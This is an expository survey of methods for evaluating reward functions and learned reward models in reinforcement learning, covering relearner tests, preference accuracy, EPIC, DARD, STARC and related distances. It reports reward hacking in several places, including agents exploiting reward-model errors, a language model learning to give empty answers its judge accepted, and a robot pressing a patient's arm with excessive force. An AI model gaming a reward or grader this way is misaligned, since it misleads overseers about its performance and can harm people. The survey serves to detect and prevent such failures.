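In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues measured how strongly a reward function's success depends on the learning algorithm. They used a version of Singh and co-workers' hungry-animal task, in which the animal can eat only when it is not thirsty. Food and water are in different corners of a small grid, and the true score is the number of steps without hunger. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms on each of 107 reward functions written by human experts, all with the correct optimal policy in the easier layouts.

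One reward function gave an average score of 232,055 with DDQN, a variant of DQN, and 107 with A2C. Because this was the most extreme case among many, Booth and colleagues ran it another 30 times with each algorithm. The ranges they report for those runs centre on about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C, so the gap was smaller than it first appeared but still large. They also ranked all 107 functions by their scores with each algorithm. The DDQN and A2C rankings had a correlation of −0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The highest correlation between any two algorithms was 0.25.

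The experts had all found reward functions that encoded the task at least roughly, so mistakes about the goal can hardly explain these reversals. If a score mainly reflected how accurately the reward function represents the task, a function that worked well with one algorithm should usually work well with another.

Choosing rewards by their scores can also lead designers away from the task. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning to find the best combination of reward and algorithm within an hour. In 53 per cent of cases, the optimal policy under the final reward function was wrong in at least some layouts. A common mistake was to rate how pleasant each state was without considering that rewards accumulate. One participant gave a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to drink forever.

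### Errors outside the agent's experience

An agent's score does not test the rewards for states the agent never reached. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a robot whose designer specifies rewards for the types of terrain present during development, such as grass and dirt. The robot could score perfectly on that terrain and still drive into lava it encounters later. Its terrain classifier was not trained on lava, so the classifier's output there is meaningless and the resulting reward is arbitrary.

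A reward model that worked for one agent can fail for a new one even in the same environment. Once an agent plays well, it stops visiting large parts of the environment, and the reward model's errors there no longer affect its score. A new agent may visit those parts while it learns. Researchers can test for this by freezing the reward model and training a new agent on it from scratch. When Ibarz and colleagues did this in Atari, the score collapsed in several games.

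### The fragility study

Ibarz and colleagues covered this test in half a page, and McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) devoted a whole study to it, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They call the agent that trains alongside the reward model the *sampler*, because it supplies the clips for comparison, and they call the new agent the *relearner*. In all their experiments, a program generated the preferences from the true reward with the Bradley–Terry formula, so the preferences contained no errors of human judgement.

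McKinney and colleagues ran their main experiment in HalfCheetah, where the true reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for strong movements. They trained the reward model on 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, collected in 50 rounds of about 40. They varied only the sampler's total training, from 1 million to 8 million steps, so it trained for 20,000 steps between rounds in the shortest condition and 160,000 in the longest. They repeated the procedure ten times for each training length, then trained five relearners on each finished reward model, using the same learning algorithm and settings as the sampler.

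Longer training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. An experimenter who looked only at the samplers would have chosen the 8-million-step condition, whose reward models produced the worst relearners.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the clips were responsible. Nearly all the clips in one of the 8-million-step runs showed fast running, while those in a 1-million-step run covered the whole range from poor to good movement. If the sampler already runs well after 5 of the 50 rounds, for example, only about 200 of the 2,000 comparisons can show how a beginner moves. The reward model then learns to distinguish fast running from slightly faster running, but may give poor guidance to a new agent still thrashing on the ground. The original agent passed through that stage early, when most of the data was clips of clumsy movement.

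This explanation fits the result, but McKinney and colleagues did not test it separately. They changed the length of training, which in turn changed the clips. A direct test would be to add clips of poor movement to the 8-million-step data and check whether the relearners recover.

McKinney and colleagues' second experiment shows another kind of failure. The *stay inside* environment is a 20 × 20 grid, divided by a wall with a gap two cells wide. Cells have true rewards between −1 and 10, and the agent does well by staying in the inner half. The reward model learned from 2,500 comparisons of 30-step clips, and they repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. They calculated a near-optimal policy for the finished reward model directly, so the relearner did not have to explore.

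When the reward model was a single neural network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. The samplers had spent most of their time in the inner half, so few clips from the outer half constrained the network's predictions. In some runs the network gave outer cells higher rewards than any inner cell, errors that McKinney and colleagues call "reward delusions". The calculation includes every cell, so these errors affected it even in cells the sampler had no reason to visit.

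When McKinney and colleagues averaged the outputs of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The networks learned from different random selections of the comparisons, so they tended to make different mistakes in cells without data. Suppose the inner cells offer a reward of up to 10, and the five networks predict 14, 2, 3, −1 and 2 for an outer cell. A planner that uses only the first network leaves for that cell, while one that uses the average, which is 4, stays inside. Averaging barely changed the samplers' performance, so one could not tell from the samplers' scores that it made the reward model so much more reliable.

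Relearners don't always fail. In a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 10 in one corner, training the sampler for longer did not harm them, even though the reward model, measured directly, moved further from the true reward after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small environment the sampler either finds the best policy for the learned reward or fails completely, so a gradual decline is unlikely.

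The study is small and its true rewards are simple, so it is uncertain whether the same causes explain the failures in Atari or whether averaging several networks would help there. McKinney and colleagues also argue that if a learned reward can train only the agent it was learned alongside, the method has learned a policy from preferences and used the reward as a temporary aid.

A more recent test had better results. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a flawed, human-written reward function and learn a correction from preferences. Each comparison is between an episode from the current agent and one from a fixed reference policy, which exposes behaviour that the flawed reward overrates. Their tasks include traffic control, pandemic policy and controlling insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients,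 where the original reward gave the cost of treatment more weight than the patients' health. In these three tasks, new agents trained on the repaired reward reached near-optimal performance.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained agents for longer than they had during the repair. Performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. They advise training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible if the goal is a good agent, but the deterioration means that the insulin reward is reliable only under limited optimisation.

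### When a high score is stronger evidence

A defender of scores can reply that optimisation is a severe test of the reward model. Suppose a strong agent trains for a long time only on the reward model, without the environment reward, and its true score never falls. If the model had a serious error that the agent could find, the agent would probably have exploited it and its true score would have fallen.

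Training can exploit flaws in a reward very effectively. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports that more capable agents often earned more of a faulty reward and less of the true one than weaker agents did. In Gupta and Joshi's controlled arithmetic tasks, training with a grader that also accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced the model's accuracy to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under correct grading. A high true score after long training on a learned reward is therefore real evidence in favour of the reward model.

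How much a higher score shows about the reward model depends on what the agent could discover. In the same tasks, the damage from a loophole grew with how often the model triggered it at the start and how much extra reward it then gained. When a loophole gave the extra reward only half the time, the model did not exploit it. A loophole that the model almost never triggers can also remain hidden, and a stronger or more exploratory agent may find it later. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* found that the true reward fell sharply once agents passed certain capability thresholds, so a smooth trend among weaker agents may not continue.

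Chance also affects how a training run turns out. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which a language model judged the answers and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the trained model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. If each run has a 50 per cent chance of finding such a loophole, the chance that five independent runs all miss it is only about 3 per cent.

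Optimisation also tests for one kind of error, rating bad behaviour above good behaviour, much better than for others. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), a study of rewards from image-and-text models, similarly found that wrongly given rewards lowered the final score more than wrongly withheld ones. But if a reward model confuses a bad attempt with a terrible one, an agent that performs well never encounters the error. The error can still matter to someone who uses the model to choose among mediocre attempts.

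### When the agent is the product

Some developers need only a good agent and can discard the reward model after training. In the optimal-reward framework of Singh and co-workers, the best reward is defined as the one that leads a given learner to the best results, even if it describes the goal poorly. McKinney and colleagues accept this for an agent that only has to work in the environment where it trained.

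On this view, performance is the right measure and fidelity doesn't matter. The developer still has to test the agent under the conditions it will face, because the agent's training score doesn't cover the lava either. But the developer can run this test without inspecting the reward model.

The argument no longer applies when someone reuses the reward model. A company might use it to train a larger agent, train the same agent for longer, rank the outputs of a different system, or detect bad behaviour from its scores. In each case, the original agent's score is weak evidence of how well the reward model will judge the behaviour it is given.

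### Faithful rewards that fail

Neither success nor failure shows whether a reward is faithful. An unfaithful reward can succeed, and even the true reward can fail, as the score in Montezuma's Revenge does with an agent that explores at random.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, describes a run in which the reward stayed flat for 156 steps because the model never succeeded at the task. It recommends starting with easier tasks that the model sometimes solves, which changes the tasks but not the standard of success.

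*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) isolates the cause more clearly. A small Qwen model failed all 64 of its attempts at each of two programming tasks. GRPO therefore had nothing to learn from, so the model instead trained on its own written reviews of the failed attempts. After 40 updates, it solved one task in 1.75 per cent of attempts and the other in 3.29 per cent. The success criterion for both tasks had not changed, so the obstacle had been the learning method.

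### How much a gain should change one's mind

The following invented numbers show how to weigh a higher score as evidence. Suppose every reward model is either faithful or merely dense, meaning that it gives frequent feedback without describing the task. Before the experiment, both kinds are equally likely. Agents improve with 90 per cent of the faithful models and 70 per cent of the merely dense ones.

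Out of 200 models, 100 are faithful and 90 of those produce a gain. The other 100 are merely dense, and 70 of those produce a gain. Among the 160 models with a gain, the share of faithful ones is

90 / (90 + 70) = 0.5625

The experiment raised the probability that the model is faithful from 50 per cent to about 56. A higher score is weak evidence because it is common with both faithful and unfaithful models. How much the probability changes depends on the ratio of the two rates, here 0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.29. A ratio of 1 would leave the probability at 50 per cent.

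A failure would be more informative in this example. Agents fail with 10 faithful models and 30 merely dense ones, so after a failure the probability that the model is faithful falls to 25 per cent. This assumes that the agent can learn from a faithful reward. If poor exploration makes almost every agent fail, failures are about equally common in both groups and carry little information.

Repeating the same kind of experiment raises confidence slowly. Reaching 95 per cent would take 12 successes in a row, even if they were fully independent. Repeated runs with one algorithm in one environment are not independent, because a reward that helps the algorithm only because it is dense will probably help it again.

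A test that merely dense models usually fail gives much stronger evidence that a model is faithful. Suppose 80 per cent of faithful models pass a further test but only 30 per cent of merely dense ones do. Of the 90 faithful models with a gain, 72 pass, and of the 70 merely dense ones, 21 pass. The probability that a model passing both tests is faithful rises to 72 / 93, or about 77 per cent. This assumes that, within each group, the result of the first test doesn't affect the chance of passing the second.

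### Controls that would raise the probability

Each control below either tests whether something other than a better reward model can produce the same gain, or creates conditions in which a hidden error in the reward model could lower the score.

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Equally dense rewards with shuffled timing | Whether the gain needs the right reward at the right step |
| Replacement as well as addition | Whether the environment reward was covering for errors |
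| New agents trained from scratch | Whether the finished model can guide a beginner |
| A second learning algorithm | Whether the reward merely suits one learner |
| Longer optimisation | Whether the true score falls once the agent finds loopholes |

To shuffle the timing, an experimenter can reassign the model's rewards from an episode to random steps of that episode before the agent learns from them. The number of rewards, their sizes and their total stay the same. If the agent improves just as much, the gain did not depend on which steps the model rewarded. The total may still indicate which episodes were good, so a stricter version also exchanges rewards between episodes. The control agent should receive any extra information that the reward uses, such as the object positions in Read and Reward. The baseline also needs to be equally well tuned for both agents.

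Replacing the environment reward with the reward model's output removes a signal that could otherwise correct an agent the reward model has misled. A high score under this control still doesn't prove that the reward model is good, because agents trained on a novelty bonus alone also scored well in Montezuma's Revenge. The bonus would be less likely to produce high scores in a game where exploring and scoring points conflict, so it helps to run this control in several environments.

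A new agent should start from random behaviour, and the reward model should stay frozen throughout training. The results of McKinney and colleagues suggest training several new agents on several reward models, because a single agent could succeed by luck. If the new agents fail, the experimenter should also train an agent on the true reward. If that agent fails too, the learning algorithm is the more likely cause.

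The second algorithm should differ from the first in a way that matters for the task. Booth and colleagues found some agreement between PPO and A2C, both policy-gradient methods, and essentially none between A2C and DDQN. The Enduro results with synthetic labels also depended on whether the agent used DQN or A2C. For language models, Shao and colleagues recommend repeating experiments on a different model family, because a Qwen model can improve with almost any reward.

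Longer optimisation is easy to run, but the experimenter should track both the learned reward and the true score well beyond the point where the original training stopped. If the learned reward rises while the true score falls, that indicates reward hacking. If both level off, the reward model has passed the test for that agent and that amount of training.

All five controls still depend on behaviour that some agent chooses. If no agent comes near the lava, the reward model's error about lava affects none of the results. To find the error, someone has to show the model a picture of lava and check the reward.

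## Comparing a reward model directly with the true reward

In a benchmark, the experimenter knows the true reward function, so they can run it and the reward model on the same behaviour and compare the outputs. They don't have to wait for an agent to reach a hazard such as lava, and they can test behaviour that no trained agent would choose. The comparison is difficult because two rewards can differ at almost every step and still favour the same policies, or look nearly alike and favour very different ones.

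### Preference accuracy

The simplest measure is preference accuracy, the share of pairs of behaviours that a reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward or a human judge. Researchers calculate it on pairs not used in training. It is a natural test for a model fitted to comparisons, and benchmarks of reward models for language models also use it.

A weakness of pairwise accuracy is that it counts every mistake equally. Suppose a reward model ranks 99 of 100 episodes correctly but gives its highest score to the worst one. The episodes form 4,950 pairs, and the model misranks only the 99 that include the worst episode. Its accuracy is 98 per cent, but anyone who picks the episode with the highest score gets the worst one. Training an agent also searches for the highest score, over far more behaviours than a test set contains.

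*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed how badly this can turn out in three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. A program compared episodes by their true reward. The episodes came from an expert agent that took random actions with varying frequency, so they ranged from very good to very poor. The researchers fitted each reward model to 52,326 comparisons and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other episodes. They then trained new agents on the finished model for a million steps.

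| Task | Test accuracy | Success after training on the reward model | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the agent trained on the reward model received a higher total reward from that model than the successful agent trained on the true reward did, so poor learning doesn't explain these failures. In the feeding task, the totals were 277 and 124.

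The data is also less varied than the number of comparisons implies. The total of 52,326 is exactly the number of pairs that 324 episodes can form, just as 60 episodes form 1,770 pairs, so the training set probably contained only a few hundred episodes.

### Features that predict the reward only in the data

The feeding task shows what went wrong. Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres, with the mouth at 0 and negative values in front of the face. The true reward for closeness is −|x|, the negative of the spoon's distance from the mouth. In most training episodes the spoon approached from the front, where x is negative and −|x| equals x, so a model that rewards x ranks those episodes correctly. But 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the true reward is −20 and the learned reward is +20, so the trained agent moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

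In Reacher, the true reward depends on the distance to the target and the effort of moving. In the training data, high reward happened to be slightly correlated with fast-turning joints. The reward model learned this correlation, and the agent folded its arm and spun at speeds far outside the range in the training data. A small error in the weight on joint speed became a large error in the predicted reward because the agent could make joint speed so high.

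Held-out test pairs could not reveal either error because they came from the same kind of episode as the training pairs. Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved results in Reacher. It did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the model needs.

More accurate reward models sometimes produced worse agents. When the simulated judge made its choices with some randomness, test accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect judge, but the resulting agents were far worse. Some models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy produced worse agents than models with 98.5 per cent trained on less data.

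### Why comparing rewards step by step misleads

Since the true reward is a known function, one could compare its values directly with the reward model's instead of comparing rankings. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when a scatter plot of the two forms a rising straight line, −1 when it forms a falling one and 0 when there is no linear relation.

The five-state corridor, where the agent can take seven different steps, shows the problem. The table compares the true reward with two others. The first is the perfectly shaped reward, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The second adds a bonus of 0.3 to the true reward for every step right, and it makes a far-sighted agent step back and forth forever.

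| Step | True reward | Perfectly shaped reward | True reward plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −0.154 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −0.171 | 0 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Correlation with the true reward | 1 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

The shaped reward is harmless but has a correlation of 0.35 with the true reward, while the reward with the bonus keeps the agent from ever finishing and has a correlation of 0.95. Anyone choosing by correlation would pick the wrong one. Shaping moves reward between steps, which changes the individual values a great deal without changing the best behaviour. The bonus changes each value only a little, but the agent can collect it repeatedly.

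### EPIC removes the shaping first

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC) distance, a measure that ignores shaping. EPIC first converts each reward function to a standard form that shaping does not change, then correlates the standard forms.

The conversion, called *canonicalisation*, uses random states S and S′ and a random action A, all drawn independently:

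C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

To read this formula, let M(s) be the average reward for jumping from state s to a random state. The formula then becomes

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γM̄

where M̄ is the average of M over all states. Apart from that constant, canonicalisation is itself potential-based shaping, with M as the potential.

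Now suppose someone has already shaped the reward with a potential Φ, whose average over all states is Φ̄. This changes M(s) by γΦ̄ − Φ(s). The four terms of the formula therefore change by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′)

−γΦ̄ + Φ(s)

−γ²Φ̄ + γΦ̄

These changes add up to zero, so the shaped and unshaped rewards have the same standard form.

The second stage samples transitions from a *coverage distribution*, which the experimenter chooses, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms. The *Pearson distance* is

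D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The Pearson distance between two rewards is 0 if they are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly negatively correlated. Multiplying either reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the distance, which is appropriate for an agent that discounts future rewards and never stops acting, because neither change affects its best policy.

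Correlating the total rewards of whole episodes handles shaping correctly only under certain conditions. Shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state from the return, so episodes with different starting states change by different amounts. In a task where an agent moves along a line from random starting points, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0.56 between the returns of two equivalent rewards, while EPIC correctly gave nearly zero.

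### What EPIC's regret bound allows

EPIC includes jumps between states that are impossible in the training environment, because they might become possible elsewhere. Suppose a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks them A, C, B. An agent that can reach A behaves perfectly. If A becomes unreachable, an agent following the same reward goes to C, the worst of the three. Comparing the reward functions can detect this error, even though it doesn't affect a trained agent's score in the first environment.

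Gleave and colleagues prove a bound that also holds when the environment's transitions change. If an agent follows the best policy for reward R_B, its regret under the true reward R_A is at most

16 · K · ‖R_A‖ · D / (1 − γ)

Here D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖ is the root mean square of the true reward over the coverage distribution. K measures how well that distribution covers the transitions that the two optimal policies make. For every transition, K times its probability under the coverage distribution must be at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition at any given time. If the coverage distribution leaves out a transition that one of these policies makes, no finite K exists and the bound gives no guarantee.

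The regret approaches zero as D does, but a distance that looks small can still allow a large regret. In the corridor example, suppose all 25 jumps between the five states are equally likely and there is no reward after the end. The perfectly shaped reward then has an EPIC distance of 0, and the reward with the 0.3 bonus, given for any jump to the right, has a distance of about 0.13. With two actions, K is 50, and the bound allows a regret of about 400, although an agent can lose at most 1 in this task. The agent actually loses its entire true return, because it never reaches the goal.

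### Predicting the returns of new agents

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts the true return of agents trained from scratch. In their task, a point has to move around a wall to a goal. They learned four reward models: one from numerical reward labels, one from preferences, and two from an expert's demonstrations using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. They wrote a fifth reward, "Mirage", by hand. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

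The table gives the EPIC distance from the true reward for three coverage distributions, which come from an agent acting at random, an expert, and a mixture of the two. The last two columns give the average true return of new agents in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

| Reward | Distance (random) | Distance (expert) | Distance (mixture) | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
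|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| From reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| From preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| From demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| From demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, small distances went with good returns and large distances with poor ones, even after the wall had moved. The agents trained alongside the two models learned from demonstrations achieved returns of −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as good as training on the true reward, so both models would have looked excellent if judged by those agents. Their distances from the true reward were large, however, which could be measured without any further training. New agents trained on these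 models then failed, much as the relearners of McKinney and colleagues did.

The distance for Mirage depends heavily on the coverage distribution. A random agent rarely gets as far as the false goal, and an expert does not head for it, so both distributions give a distance close to zero. The mixture gets around the wall and then strays, reaching the false goal often enough to raise the distance to 0.40.

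### DARD uses transitions that can happen

A learned reward model has no data on impossible jumps, so its outputs there are arbitrary. EPIC's averages include those outputs. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a household robot that teleports across a room. Their alternative, the *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD), replaces the random jumps with transitions from a model of the environment:

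C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

The formula has the same four terms as EPIC's, but S′ is now a state that the agent can reach from s in one step, and S″ is one it can reach from s′. The potentials still cancel. The last term can still contain an impossible transition, because S″ follows from s′ and not from S′, but the two states in that transition are at least close together.

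Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. Agents trained on this reward to steer past bouncing balls did at least as well as those trained on the true reward. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64, close to the 0.71 of an unrelated reward, while its DARD distance was 0.

The same difference appeared with learned rewards. In Reacher, agents had an average return of 82 when trained on a model fitted to reward labels and 33 when trained on one fitted to preferences. With transitions from random play, EPIC placed the preference model slightly closer to the true reward, at 0.165 against 0.182. DARD ranked the two models correctly, with 0.064 for the preference model and 0.050 for the other, but those distances are too close to show how much worse the agents trained on the preference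 model would perform.

DARD assumes that the environment's transitions will stay the same in deployment, so it lacks EPIC's robustness to changes in them. It also does badly when all the transitions near a state have almost the same reward, as when a robot moves a tiny distance at each step and its reward is the negative of its distance to the goal. After DARD subtracts the nearby average, little remains except the reward model's noise.

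### STARC compares how rewards rank policies

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) examines when two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment. They do if they differ only by shaping, by rescaling, or in how they spread the same average reward for an action over its possible next states. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for the first state and 0 for the second, while another gives 0.5 for both. The action's average reward is the same, so every policy has the same expected return under both rewards. EPIC can still report a difference between such rewards. *STARC metrics* (for "standardised reward comparison") ignore all three differences, as well as rewards for impossible transitions.

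STARC is a family of distances. A convenient member uses a canonicalisation called *value-adjusted levelling*. The experimenter fixes any policy π, for example one that acts at random, and calculates

C(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

V is the value of each state under π and the reward R, and S′ is the actual next state. The expression is the advantage of each action under the fixed policy. Shaping does not change these advantages. The next step divides them by their overall size, and the last step measures the distance between the two results.

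When the policy in the corridor moves left or right at random, a step right has the advantages below. A step left has the same advantages with the opposite sign.

| Step right from state | True reward or perfectly shaped reward | True reward plus 0.3 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.157 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.279 | 0.002 |

With the bonus, finishing from state 3 is barely better than turning back, because an agent that finishes gives up all later bonuses. On EPIC's scale from 0 to 1, the STARC distance is about 0.48, while the EPIC distance is 0.13. The perfectly shaped reward has a distance of 0 by both measures.

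Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds. Suppose someone replaces one policy with another that the reward model rates at least as highly. The upper bound states that

true return lost ≤ U · (best true return − worst true return) · distance

The constant U depends on the environment and the chosen metric. The lower bound has a smaller constant and guarantees that at least one such replacement loses a proportional amount. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. Any other distance that satisfies both bounds differs from a STARC metric by at most constant factors.

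EPIC satisfies neither bound in this form. Its own bound measures the loss relative to the size of individual rewards, which can be large even when the best and worst policies earn nearly the same return. A small bound may then still permit a loss as large as the whole difference between those policies. DARD has no proven upper bound, and it fails the lower one. Skalse and colleagues show this failure in an environment where the agent cycles through three states in a fixed order whatever it does. Two rewards that are zero on every possible transition but differ on impossible ones have a positive DARD distance, although no policy is better than any other.

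They also compared 49,152 pairs of randomly generated rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC metric with matching settings. Measuring size and distance by absolute instead of squared differences raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. Such choices can matter a great deal, since one variant of EPIC had a correlation of only 0.052. Random rewards probably have different errors from learned ones, so these figures don't show how well any of the distances would rank real reward models.

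In large environments, STARC distances have to be estimated from samples instead of calculated exactly. Skalse and colleagues did this on Reacher, using a scale from 0 to 2. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the exact distance is 0. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order is right, but the 0.90 estimate alone would not show that the shaped and true rewards are equivalent.

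### Distances from few sampled transitions

In a 10 × 10 grid, there are 10,000 pairs of starting and final squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. Even some of those may be missing from the data. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out that the usual estimate of EPIC adds up the rewards for the transitions in the data but divides by the number there would be if none were missing. Each missing transition then counts as a reward of zero, and the shaping terms no longer cancel.

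One example uses 1,000 random potentials to shape a reward over eight states. EPIC should convert every shaped version to the same standard form. The standard deviation of its result for one transition was 0 when all transitions were sampled, 2.84 when a third were missing, and 7.36 when 77 per cent were missing. The unshaped reward was only 1.

The *Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance* (SRRD) averages over next states that occur in the data. This alone would leave some shaping in the reward, so the formula has four more terms to cancel it. If the data contain nearly all the transitions that follow naturally from the sampled states, the largest possible shaping error is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. In two simulated tasks on a 20 × 20 grid, SRRD needed fewer samples than either to identify equivalent rewards. When the agent could only move to neighbouring squares, EPIC did almost as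 badly as a plain correlation.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which agent had produced a set of recorded games, by finding the most similar rewards from known agents. When the reward was the game score in Montezuma's Revenge, SRRD identified the right agent 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 for EPIC, 68.3 for DARD and 66.4 for a plain correlation. This shows that SRRD picks up real similarities between rewards, but the experiment didn't test whether a small distance means that a reward is safe to train on.

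Nyanhongo and colleagues object that STARC metrics based on value functions take a lot of computation. In a large environment, estimating the values requires training a neural network. This can take about as much computation as training an agent, which direct comparison was meant to avoid. The objection has some merit, but evaluating a fixed policy, such as the random policy, is still easier than finding the best one. The random policy also visits states that a trained agent would avoid, so evaluating it gives information that the agent's score does not.

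### What a small distance leaves open

All these distances depend on which transitions are used for the comparison. Tien and colleagues calculated EPIC for their reward models on two sets of data. On the data used to fit the models, those fitted to noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than those fitted to perfect ones. On the states that agents visited while training on the models, those fitted to perfect preferences were closer. The second result matched the agents' poor performance, but getting it required training the agents first. A broad mixture of expert, random and partly trained behaviour is a reasonable compromise, although it can still miss a rare state where the reward model has a large error.

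A small distance is also a poor guide to how quickly an agent will learn. The true reward in the corridor and its perfectly shaped version have a distance of 0, even though the shaped version gives the agent feedback on every wrong step and the true reward gives none until the agent reaches the goal.

The reference reward can also be wrong, and a reward model with a distance of zero from it would have the same flaw. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of systems in which language models write and revise reward code, includes two tasks in which a simulated humanoid must walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 trained policies reached more than 75 per cent of the reward that came with the task, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripted policies earned a similar amount by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

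Researchers still use EPIC where a trusted reference exists. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026), for example, uses it to score predicted rewards against the known distance to a goal. Those rewards depend only on the current state, so EPIC reduces to the Pearson distance without canonicalisation. Skipping canonicalisation would be a mistake for a reward model that may contain shaping, as the corridor's correlation of 0.35 shows.

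### When there is no true reward

Outside benchmarks there is usually no true reward to compare with. A person can still rank some episodes, and the experimenter can check whether the reward model ranks them the same way. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this into a number, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. Without ties, it is

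(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

Their example is a self-driving car that receives a reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who completes 90 per cent of trips safely and crashes on the other 10 per cent earns 4 on average, more than a parked car, but most people would prefer the parked car. These four options form six pairs. The ranking by reward matches people's ranking on five pairs and differs on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the coefficient if the options in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

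Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose the better of two reward functions for the hungry-animal task. They chose the one that produced better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the reward functions and a ranking of 12 episodes, and 93 per cent of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The ranking came from the task's true score, so the study shows how much the coefficient helps when the ranking has no errors.

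Without ties, the coefficient is twice the preference accuracy minus one. An accuracy of 96.6 per cent, like that of the reward model used to train a robot arm to spin, gives a coefficient of 0.93. The choice of episodes therefore matters more than the choice between these two measures. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using different kinds of episodes, which they generate with agents partly trained on different rewards. For a learned model, the set should also include episodes from an agent trained on that model, since these are the most likely to contain the model errors that the agent exploits.

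Human judges can also miss problems. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters watched videos and judged whether a robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on tasks that involved assisting a patient. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the task's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Judges need measurements as well as video because force is hard to see.

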